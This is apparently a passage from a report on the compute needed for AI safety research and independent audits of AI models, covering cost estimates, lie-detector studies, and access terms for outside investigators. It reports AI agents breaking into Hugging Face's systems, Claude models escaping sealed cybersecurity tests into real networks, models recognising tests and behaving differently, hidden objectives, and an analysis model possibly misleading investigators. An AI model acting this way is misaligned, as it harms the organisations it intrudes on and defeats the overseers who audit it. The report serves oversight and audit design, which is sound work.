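A training run of 670 GPU-hours uses about 7% of a Gateway award on Isambard-AI, but most experiments need more than one run. A team that compares four versions of the training data, with three random seeds for each, needs 12 runs. That takes about 8,000 GPU-hours, which is most of the award.

The largest award in the UK's Open Access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would supply about 2 × 10^24 operations at the same rate. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates are around ten times that amount. The award would therefore be too small to repeat the training of a leading model from 2023, let alone a current one.

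Few safety teams would want to train a model from scratch, because most of their work starts from a model somebody else has trained. In a 2024 survey of academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70% to 80% of respondents used GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and 57% used them for analysing models. Only 17% pre-trained models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### What the rules leave out

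The rules count every parameter for every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the estimate for these models should use the number of active parameters. The rules also omit the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Their estimates are therefore too low for agents that build up long records of their own actions.

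The rate of 4 × 10^14 assumes an H100 with well-tuned software. An A100 can't reach it, since its peak is 3.1 × 10^14. Khandelwal and colleagues compared measured training times for the Pythia models with estimates based on each chip's peak speed. With default settings, training took about six times as long as estimated. The best settings they found made training 4.3 times faster on average, which removes most of the gap.

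A lack of memory can rule out an experiment, whatever its compute estimate. With default settings, 9 of the 20 combinations of Pythia model and multi-GPU machine would not run, but all 20 ran with better settings. Finding those settings took nearly 3,000 test configurations and about 2,000 GPU-hours, three times as many as the 670-hour run. A team with a single small project would do better to copy published settings.

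The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The largest one in the benchmark has 6.9 billion parameters, so the rule gives about 8,600 GPU-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The benchmark's figure is 32 days on eight H100s, or about 6,100 GPU-hours. The assumed rate is a little low for a team with excellent settings and far too high for one that uses the defaults.

The compute needed for evaluation runs is harder to estimate. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the GPU must read the parameters from memory again for each new token. Unless the operator runs many requests together, the GPU is idle most of the time while it waits for memory. The second rule therefore gives a minimum for generated text, and the real figure can be many times higher.

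### An itemised bill

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full cost of a study on self-improvement, which examined which problems a language model gains or loses the ability to solve when it trains on its own answers. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, an openly published model with 8 billion parameters, on Tinker, a hosted service that charges by usage.

The study took 48 runs and 5.3 billion generated tokens, and cost $3,171. In each of three rounds, the model answered 256 maths problems and then trained on the answers that a filter selected as correct. One filter compared each answer with the true one, and another took a majority vote among the model's own attempts. For comparison, a third version of the model trained on correct answers from a much larger model.

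| Type of experiment | Runs | Tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests on 1,163 problems of medium difficulty | 3 | 2,441 | $1,465 |
| Matched comparison of the filters on competition problems | 6 | 692 | $415 |
| Repeated tests of models that had not trained | 7 | 589 | $340 |
| Repeats with other random seeds | 4 | 470 | $282 |
| Reinforcement learning versions | 4 | 443 | $266 |
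| Main tests on two existing problem sets | 4 | 414 | $248 |
| Pilot tests on 112 problems | 2 | 147 | $88 |
| Building the problem set, safety probes and small pilots | 18 | 110 | about $66 |

The $3,171 bill comes to about 60 cents per million generated tokens. By the rule of thumb, running an 8-billion-parameter model for 5.3 billion tokens should take 59 GPU-hours. At Lambda's October price for an H100, the same money would have rented nearly 800 GPU-hours. The difference includes the provider's margin, the training, and some use of larger models, but it also suggests that generation is far less efficient than the rule implies. A team with its own GPUs should probably allow for several times as many GPU-hours as the rule gives.

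### Why the design set the cost

Training accounted for very little of the bill. Each of the three main runs involved about 270 training steps but nearly 600,000 test answers, because Xu and colleagues collected 128 answers to each problem and did so four times, before training and after each round. If the training examples were about as long as the test answers, testing took roughly 90 times as much arithmetic as training. The cost of such a test is approximately:

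problems × answers per problem × rounds of testing × tokens per answer × price per token

A run costs about $490, given 1,163 problems, four rounds of 128 answers per problem, about 1,360 tokens per answer and a price of 60 cents per million tokens. All of these figures except answer length are known before the work starts, and a small pilot can estimate that.

Collecting fewer answers per problem saves money, but it can make a model seem to have changed when it hasn't. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice, taking one answer per problem and using a setting that should make answers repeatable. On the second test, the model appeared to have lost the ability to solve 9 of 200 problems and gained the ability to solve 6 others. Most of the changes came from the service processing several requests together. In a separate test on the same 200 problems, sending requests one at a time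 cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. With 128 answers per problem, the untrained model appeared to lose one problem and gain none.

For a problem that the model solves half the time, 128 answers give a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Sixteen answers would take an eighth of the compute but raise the standard error to 12.5 points. That might be precise enough to compare average scores over a thousand problems, but not to tell whether the model has lost a particular skill.

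The $88 pilot, on 112 problems, was also too small to compare two methods reliably. It produced 24 changes, and a reliable comparison needed about 249 for each method. Repeating runs with different random seeds added to the cost. For majority-vote training, the number of problems lost for each one gained was 0.55 with the first seed, 1.53 with the second and 1.33 with the third, so a team that ran only the first would have thought the method did more good than harm.

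The larger tests found new failures that smaller tests would have missed. On the 1,163 problems, training on answers that matched the true solution raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model also stopped solving 106 problems it had solved before. An untrained model appears to lose about 8 problems this way over the same four rounds of testing.

The safety tests were by far the cheapest part of the study. Xu and colleagues checked whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and all six runs cost $2 in total. An early version with 10 prompts suggested a 10-point drop in refusals, which disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeats then gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so they could conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. A test twenty times as large would have been worth the extra cost of about $40.

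The same design would cost much more with larger models. At $10 per million generated tokens, for instance, 5.3 billion tokens would cost $53,000. An auditor could use fewer problems, but would then detect only large changes.

### Tests of agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Testing an agent takes more compute than testing a model that answers questions, because each step requires another call to the model and adds to the record it has to process. Auditors need these tests to find out what a system might do when it acts on its own.

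*Video2World* (2026) tests whether coding agents that use current commercial models can turn a video into a working interactive simulation. Running nine agents on all 222 tasks would take about $9,700 in API fees, 1,044 hours of ag
working time, and 286 GPU-hours on the L40S, a mid-range data-centre chip. These totals are extrapolated from per-task averages.

That is an average of about $5 a task, but the cost varied widely by model. Two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, cost about $14 a task each and made up 63% of the fees. The cheapest models cost less than $2 a task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score at about $6 a task, so a higher price did not always mean a higher score.

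The GPUs only ran and scored the simulations, which took 7 to 10 minutes per task for every agent. A grant of free GPU-hours would have covered that work but none of the $9,700. Auditors of commercial models therefore need money or API credits more than supercomputer time, unless the developer lets them run the model for free.

Other studies report costs of the same order:

- Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 a run. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, fewer than half as many as Xu and colleagues generated for a thirteenth of the price.
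- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.
- *EarlyEval* (2026) draws on a public record of costs for software-engineering tests. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a common test of fixing bugs, costs several hundred dollars for a leading model. A similar test with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three.
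- *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to see how agents adapt, cost about $50 a run with one Chinese model and $150 with another. For the most expensive models, the researchers used monthly subscriptions at about $220 each and thought that paying by the token might cost ten times as much.

Most of these figures are for one attempt at each task. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so some benchmarks require several. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, uses five attempts at each of 89 tasks. Five attempts would raise the cost of the *Video2World* test to nearly $50,000.

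Researchers are looking for ways to run evaluations with less compute. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* examines whether a smaller selection of tasks gives the same ranking, while *EarlyEval* predicts how a run will end and stops it early. Both methods suit comparisons of average ability better than safety audits, because an audit may miss a rare dangerous action that occurs only in an omitted task or would have occurred after the run was stopped.

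### Exchanging access, data and compute

Companies are often reluctant to let outsiders see the inside of their models. An auditor might try to make up for this with more queries or more computing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well this works on three audit tasks. Their method has five main steps:

1. Choose a property to measure, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a score for how well the auditor measures it.
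2. Build a detector, a small neural network that takes in what the auditor can see and gives a verdict.
3. Train and test the detector at every combination of access, data and compute.
4. Repeat this with different detector designs and keep the best score for each combination.
5. Draw lines that connect the combinations with equal scores.

If one of these lines runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, the auditor can substitute access and data for each other at that level of quality. If more of a resource never improves the score, the auditor gains nothing by asking for it.

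The lowest level of access gives only the model's answer. The next level adds the model's confidence as a number, and further levels add the hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. These layers hold the intermediate results of the model's calculation. Data means the number of queries, and compute means the number of parameters in the detector, which is very different from what compute means elsewhere in this field.

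| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 open language models |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
| Detector size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,186 to 30,000 |

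A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, which here are just yes and no. Goyal and colleagues trained all the classifiers on artificial data, so they knew the right answer for each audit. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

The method needs full access and correct answers, so only a researcher in a controlled setting can use it. The scores are also minimums, since an auditor with a better method might score higher with the same resources.

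### Fairness

The first task was to estimate the difference between the rates at which a classifier answers yes for two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller detectors, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. A larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

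The gap depends only on the model's answers, so it makes sense that access to its internals adds little. The result for compute is less convincing, because part of the benefit of a larger detector is that it can handle its input. With 100 queries, the detector receives 5,450 numbers, and a detector with a nominal size of 500 parameters had only one neuron in each layer.

An auditor could also skip the detector and subtract one group's average from the other's. The standard error would be at most 0.1 with 50 queries for each group, and at most 0.01 with 5,000 for each. The calculation takes almost no computing, so the auditor mainly needs the queries.

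### Manipulation

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gives the auditor the model's answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues made the substitution hard to spot by choosing a similar query to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The detector received the original query and the reported answer, and had to determine whether the model had given that answer to that query.

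The detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the detector had only the answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare yes or no contains no sign of which input produced it.

More access did help. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the model's numerical confidence added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details that later layers lose. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but making detectors larger rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

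The result depends on how careful the developer is. In an earlier version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite answer and did not match the model's confidence. Those inputs were borderline cases, and the confidence alone was enough to identify them almost every time. If the model is on public sale, an auditor can also run a simpler check by asking the same questions through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers.

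### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer for a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The detector had no access to the instructions.

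The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The 0.90 score used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which not every company provides. With the text of the replies alone, the score was 0.86.

The averages conceal large differences between the models. These are the scores for the largest detector:

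| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a better score than 100 with one, and on Gemma the two scored about the same. Most of the average advantage of hidden-layer access comes from Qwen. The number of transcripts that one layer can replace varies just as much between models. On Mistral, 180 transcripts with a hidden layer gave the same score as 3,000 without, so the layer replaced about 2,800 transcripts. On Qwen, no number of transcripts in the study could make up for the lack of a layer. A regulator who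 tested only one of these models could easily set the wrong access standard for another.

Using more compute improved the detectors only slightly. Making a detector 25 times as large raised the average score by at most 0.035. With 3,000 transcripts, logistic regression did about as well as the neural networks in nearly every case, and this standard statistical method runs in a few hours on an ordinary processor.

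### New kinds of lie

The detectors were much worse at recognising kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the data and hidden layers, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, choosing the wrong option on a multiple-choice question after the user stated a harmful purpose, and giving a false self-description.

The multiple-choice lies were the hardest to detect. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.49 on them for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. More training data could lower scores. With full access, the average score on new lies rose from 0.695 with 100 transcripts to 0.701 with 300, then fell to 0.668 with 3,000. Larger detectors scored 0.03 higher on average.

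A likely reason is that the detectors had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. They were not given the instruction, but the language model was, and its hidden layers may have carried traces of it. For Llama, the loss was smallest on the false self-descriptions, where the model may also have been instructed to lie. A model that deceives without being told to would carry no such traces, and this is the case that worries safety researchers most.

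The evidence on new lies is uneven because the data did not include every kind of lie for every model. The data for Gemma had only the self-descriptions, while the data for Mistral and Qwen had none. The fall is an average, and more data did help in some cases, such as Gemma's.

### How far compute can replace access

The finding that compute mattered little for two of the tasks applies to the size of a detector. It does not show how many GPU-hours an auditor needs to run a large model through thousands of tests, or how much an audit of a leading AI company would cost. Goyal and colleagues also point out that three tasks cannot represent all audits, and that only one of the three involved language models.

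The reported totals for the research are about 1,930 GPU-hours for the fairness experiments, 1,288 for the manipulation experiments and 458 for the lie detectors, mostly on desktop and workstation chips. The small classifiers needed the most hours because each experiment trained detectors many times at every combination of settings, whereas an auditor would train only a few detectors.

Running the four language models on the existing transcripts to extract their hidden layers took 2.4 GPU-hours, including 1.2 for Llama's 5,432 transcripts. By the rule of thumb, Llama's share should have taken about five minutes if transcripts average 150 tokens, so loading a model of that size presumably took much of the time. Even so, an auditor who already has the transcripts and the weights could do this kind of test in an afternoon on two rented GPUs.

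More compute cannot overcome some limits on access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

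More queries are a better substitute, but somebody has to pay to run the model for each one. Three thousand replies of a sentence or two cost very little, but the same number of agent tasks at the *Video2World* average would cost about $15,000. If the exchange rate for Mistral also held for agents, which Goyal and colleagues did not test, access to one hidden layer would save an auditor about $14,000 in fees.

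## How can an auditor get compute and stay independent?

AI companies normally keep a closed model's weights on machines they control, so an auditor with a large grant of GPU-hours on a public supercomputer can't copy the model there to test it. The tests run on the developer's hardware, and the developer decides how much of it an outsider may use. Compute from other sources is still useful for other parts of an audit.

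### What can run outside the company

An auditor can use outside GPUs to test open-weight models, which anyone may download, and to try a method on an open model before asking a company for access to a closed one. Outside machines can also run graders (models that score another model's answers) and test environments, such as a simulated office network where an agent must complete a task. The closed model sends its actions to the environment over the internet while its weights stay with the developer.

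Test environments often need few GPUs but good security. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic now imposes security requirements on outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a blog post by the compliance company Captain Compliance. A small firm that rents a few machines for a hacking test may also have to pay for network isolation and monitoring.

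Other work can happen only at the developer. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, a thorough outside investigation of an incident would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and using a model to search the training data for similar incidents. METR also recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes.

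By the rule of thumb for running a model, searching the data with an open 8-billion-parameter model would take about 11,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 97,000. An ablation test takes about as much compute as the training it repeats. No public grant would cover that for a leading model, but investigators could use less compute by repeating only a late stage of training or using a smaller model.

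Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, the risk depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the model, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of deception, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging Face break-in supports the first reason, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

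### The Hugging Face investigation

After that break-in, in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, study what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days, which OpenAI extended twice, to six in total |
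| Questions | Seven, which both sides agreed in advance; OpenAI added one of them |
| Period | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July |
| Data | OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries; no direct access to its systems |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but not the main model involved |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free API credits |
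| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms |

OpenAI says its own researchers had no access to the main model either, because the company deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. But the terms also ruled out the questions an outsider would most want to answer before trusting the next model: how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

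On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Some of these were transcripts the investigators already had. To check that this was enough, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They expanded and revised the report considerably because of the new material. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days it first offered, the public report would have been based on evidence the company selected.

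The investigators also depended on OpenAI for compute. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute and had raised the limit to 400 million by the third visit. At the higher rate, they could have processed in 13 minutes as much text as Xu and colleagues generated in their whole self-improvement study. OpenAI's filters against hacking also interfered with the analysis until the company switched them off. If OpenAI had left the filters on or kept the original limit, the investigators would have analyzed much less in six days.

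At Lambda's October price, $400,000 would have rented about 100,000 H100-hours, but it would not have bought a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol to run on them. The investigators were therefore examining the company with its own model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

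An open-weight model on GPUs inside OpenAI's offices could have provided a second opinion without the transcripts leaving the building. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters would have needed at least 630 GPU-hours to read them once, and more in practice because the rule of thumb behind this estimate undercounts the compute needed for long texts. The model would have been worse at reading them than GPT-5.6 Sol, which already made many mistakes, but it would have made different ones.

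OpenAI's control over publication seems to have done less damage. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals marked in the report. Readers can't check this, but the investigators had seen the material and were free to describe the terms.

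More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues write that their own incentives affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work, and the investigators knew that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They took no fee, so a ban on payment would not have removed this pressure, which came from needing the company's permission to investigate at all.

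### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company on the company's systems. In a pilot close to this in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

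Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, and an open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own funds. This would make them financially independent of Anthropic but limit the role to organisations that can raise the money elsewhere.

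OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will study whether models secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

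Apollo has much better terms than the July investigators did. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, which is about 500 person-days of work, compared with 18 for the July investigators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, OpenAI limits the work to agreed models, periods and questions, and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

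OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) regards this as incompatible with independence. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement describes the restriction. The restriction matters more because OpenAI had dismissed three employees the month before for mishandling confidential information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports.

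OpenAI promises Apollo the "tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing" for the first stage of its work. For METR's work, it refers to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". OpenAI hasn't published a figure in GPU-hours or tokens for either, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise is generous. If each of Apollo's six people had eight GPUs running continuously for four months, they would use about 140,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $560,000 at Lambda's price. That is little for a company that trains leading models, but more than most public programmes give a small firm.

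Evaluators need to settle their place in the queue as well as the amount of compute, because they share machines with the developer's own teams. Priority matters as much here as it does on a university cluster. If a product launch takes up every GPU in the last month of the assessment, a large allowance will be of little use. Before the agreements, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators got too few resources. A contract could guard against this by stating the amount of compute, the longest acceptable wait and a right to repeat tests after the developer changes the model.

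### What proposals and laws provide

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that defined the practice, proposes four levels of assurance. It recommends the lowest level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all leading AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them. At the top level, they should be able to rule out serious deception, which the paper describes as infeasible for now. They would presumably need their own hardware, or a way to verify that the company's machines ran the test they asked for.

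The paper's recommendations on independence are mostly about money and staff. Auditors should disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Its summary lists a company's compute allocation among the things auditors should be able to inspect. The summary's eight next steps don't include supplying auditors with compute, although the research and pilot projects the paper wants funded would presumably include some.

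The July break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law covers only a narrow class of critical incidents. Even a duty to report would not have given outside investigators any compute. The Decoder describes SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. Anthropic backed all three, but Amodei now considers transparency insufficient. He wants mandatory third-party testing in four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control, and a government agency that can block a dangerous model.

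Goyal and colleagues also see growing momentum to require audits or similar assessments, with recent laws in New York City, California and the EU. Such a requirement gives auditors a reason to be at the company. But unless the law or a regulator also sets how many tests they can run and who pays, each auditor has to negotiate those terms with the company, which knows far better than the auditor what the tests would cost.

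Leading AI companies committed to independent auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. OpenAI has presented its four agreements as part of meeting that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Five routes to compute

Auditors can now get compute in four ways, and a pooled fund would add a fifth. AI companies or other donors would pay into the fund, voluntarily or through a levy, and an independent body would use it to pay for auditors' compute.

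| Route | Independence from the developer | Confidentiality | Speed | Scale | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | Low | Protects the developer's secrets but may expose the auditor's plans | From a day to months, as the developer decides | Potentially very large | Mostly staff |
| Developer's paid interface | Medium | The developer receives every question | Usually immediate | Up to the account's usage limit | About $5 per agent task in *Video2World* |
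| Rented cloud | High | Good, if the contract protects the data | Immediate when GPUs are free | Depends on budget and supply | About $4 to $7 per H100-hour |
| Public allocation | High | Varies; some programmes require publication | Days to months | Usually up to 50,000 GPU-hours at short notice | Free, though firms may have to fund part of the project |
| Pooled fund | High, if donors have no say over awards | Set by the fund | Depends on its rules | Depends on its income | None |

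Only the developer's machines give access to unreleased models, hidden layers and training data. For the rest of an audit, an auditor with an ordinary paid account has an advantage over embedded evaluators. The auditor sees what other customers see, and the developer can't easily prepare special answers for a customer it doesn't recognise. But the filters that OpenAI switched off for the July investigators would stay on, and an ordinary customer would be unlikely to get 400 million tokens a minute.

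Free credits are a compromise between these routes. METR's policy is to refuse payment from developers for such assessments but accept API credits. Credits create less dependence than a fee because an auditor can't pay salaries with them. But the developer still decides how many credits to give, and therefore how much the auditor can find out. Six days of the same access would have cost METR about $400,000 at list price, far more than most small audit firms could afford.

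An auditor that rents compute from a cloud provider doesn't need to get it from the AI developer, but may still rely on the developer's commercial partners. Companies that supply AI infrastructure profit when AI companies grow, and according to CNBC, they are among those now writing the rules on oversight. A cloud provider has little reason to interfere with one customer's tests, but an auditor whose findings could hurt the provider's largest client might prefer a smaller or foreign provider.

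An auditor who uses publicly allocated compute depends on the state instead of a company. This is better for auditing commercial models, unless the findings embarrass the government that runs the computer. The more common obstacle is that public programmes support research and product development, and an audit may not count as either.

With a pooled fund, the company being audited would not pay its auditor directly. The UK's Alignment Project is the closest existing example, but it pays for research rather than audits, and it lets each funder score applications. An audit fund would need to remove funders from scoring, because a developer could otherwise give a low score to the audit firm that had criticised it most.

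Such a fund would not need to be large. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. One percent of either company's annual amount, $2 million, would rent about 500,000 H100-hours from Lambda.

The fund could reserve GPUs so that auditors can start quickly. Forty H100s at the March price for a one-year contract would cost about $820,000 and supply 350,000 GPU-hours. If auditors used them less than 59% of the time, renting on demand from Lambda would be cheaper, but Lambda might not have GPUs free when an auditor needed them. A fund might reasonably accept some idle time to make sure GPUs are available, as a fire service does with its crews and engines.

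The fund could also pay for API access, but auditors would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model on its machines. A fund therefore works best if auditors also have a legal right to that access.

### A small firm with three weeks

Suppose a British audit firm with twelve employees has three weeks to complete 20,000 GPU-hours of tests on a newly released open-weight model. It would need 40 GPUs running day and night.

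The UK's Rapid Access route offers 20,000 GPU-hours. The firm is eligible to apply because of its size and UK registration, and UKRI does not limit how many applications an organisation can make. Access can take two weeks, which would leave the firm one week in which it would have to run 119 GPUs nonstop to use all the hours. If access took one week, it would need only 60 GPUs. The firm could apply on the first day and prepare its tests on a few rented GPUs while it waited.

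Purpose is a bigger problem than time, because Rapid Access is for developing products. UKRI staff check whether a project's aims are in scope, whether AIRR would add value, and whether the paperwork raises concerns. Trying out a new testing tool on the open model would probably qualify as a feasibility study, but using an established method to write a report for a client probably would not.

The subsidy rules could also make the free hours less attractive. A small firm would have to contribute £76,400 if UKRI classified its project as experimental development, whereas renting 20,000 GPU-hours from Lambda would cost about $80,000 (£60,000). AIRR would still save the firm money if it already planned to spend £76,400 on the project.

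Of the other British routes that Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists, Gateway is too small and AI Open Access has closed.

A similar firm in the EU could get enough compute in time through Fast Lane, but again for innovation, not routine audits. In the United States, 20,000 H100-hours would use about 2.7 million ACCESS credits. That requires an Accelerate project, which starts with only 1.5 million credits, and ACCESS would expect the firm to publish its results.

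Renting is the only option that doesn't depend on what the compute will be used for, and the firm could start the same day if 40 GPUs were available. If it has a fixed deadline, it should reserve the GPUs as soon as it knows the date, and use any public award to save money on later work.

If the model were closed but the developer sold public access to it, the firm should not ask for 20,000 GPU-hours, because it would need GPUs only for graders and environments. It could spend most of the $80,000 on the developer's paid interface, which would buy about 16,000 agent tasks at $5 each.

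The firm would need an invitation to audit an unreleased model. The July investigators started work at OpenAI the day they agreed the terms, so companies can move fast when they want to. But OpenAI took 65 days after its September pledge to sign its first embedded assessors, all of them organisations already well known in the field.

### Checking that granted time goes to audits

Any scheme that gives auditors free or priority compute will attract people who want it for something else. A startup could call itself an auditor and use the compute to train a product. Providers therefore need to check how the compute is used, but audits involve information that the provider may have no right to see.

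The usual records show how much time a project used but little about its purpose. UKRI's Innovator route, now closed, held back the full award until a project had proved its intended use feasible and scalable, for example by having used at least 10,000 GPU-hours. That much use shows that a team can run jobs on the machine, but not whether they were the right jobs.

A provider can also learn a little from the pattern of jobs. A team that trains a large model typically needs many GPUs for days at a time and saves checkpoints of several gigabytes or more, while an evaluation usually consists of many short, independent jobs. A provider can see from its ordinary logs that a project that promised half-hour tests has been running 64 GPUs for a week. Smaller misuse is harder to spot, because audits often include some fine-tuning and a team can save the answers from a test and later use them to train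 another model.

Providers can also check which model a job loads without reading the auditor's questions. They compute a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the fingerprints of published models. This fails once the auditor fine-tunes the model, because the changed file's fingerprint no longer matches any of them.

Someone has to read a job's code and data to establish its purpose. Doing this for every job could expose test questions, security flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and clients' confidential documents. A developer that learned the test questions in advance could train its model to pass the test. If the audit runs on the developer's own machines, the people checking the jobs work for the company under audit, and even a list of the auditor's searches would show them what the auditor suspected.

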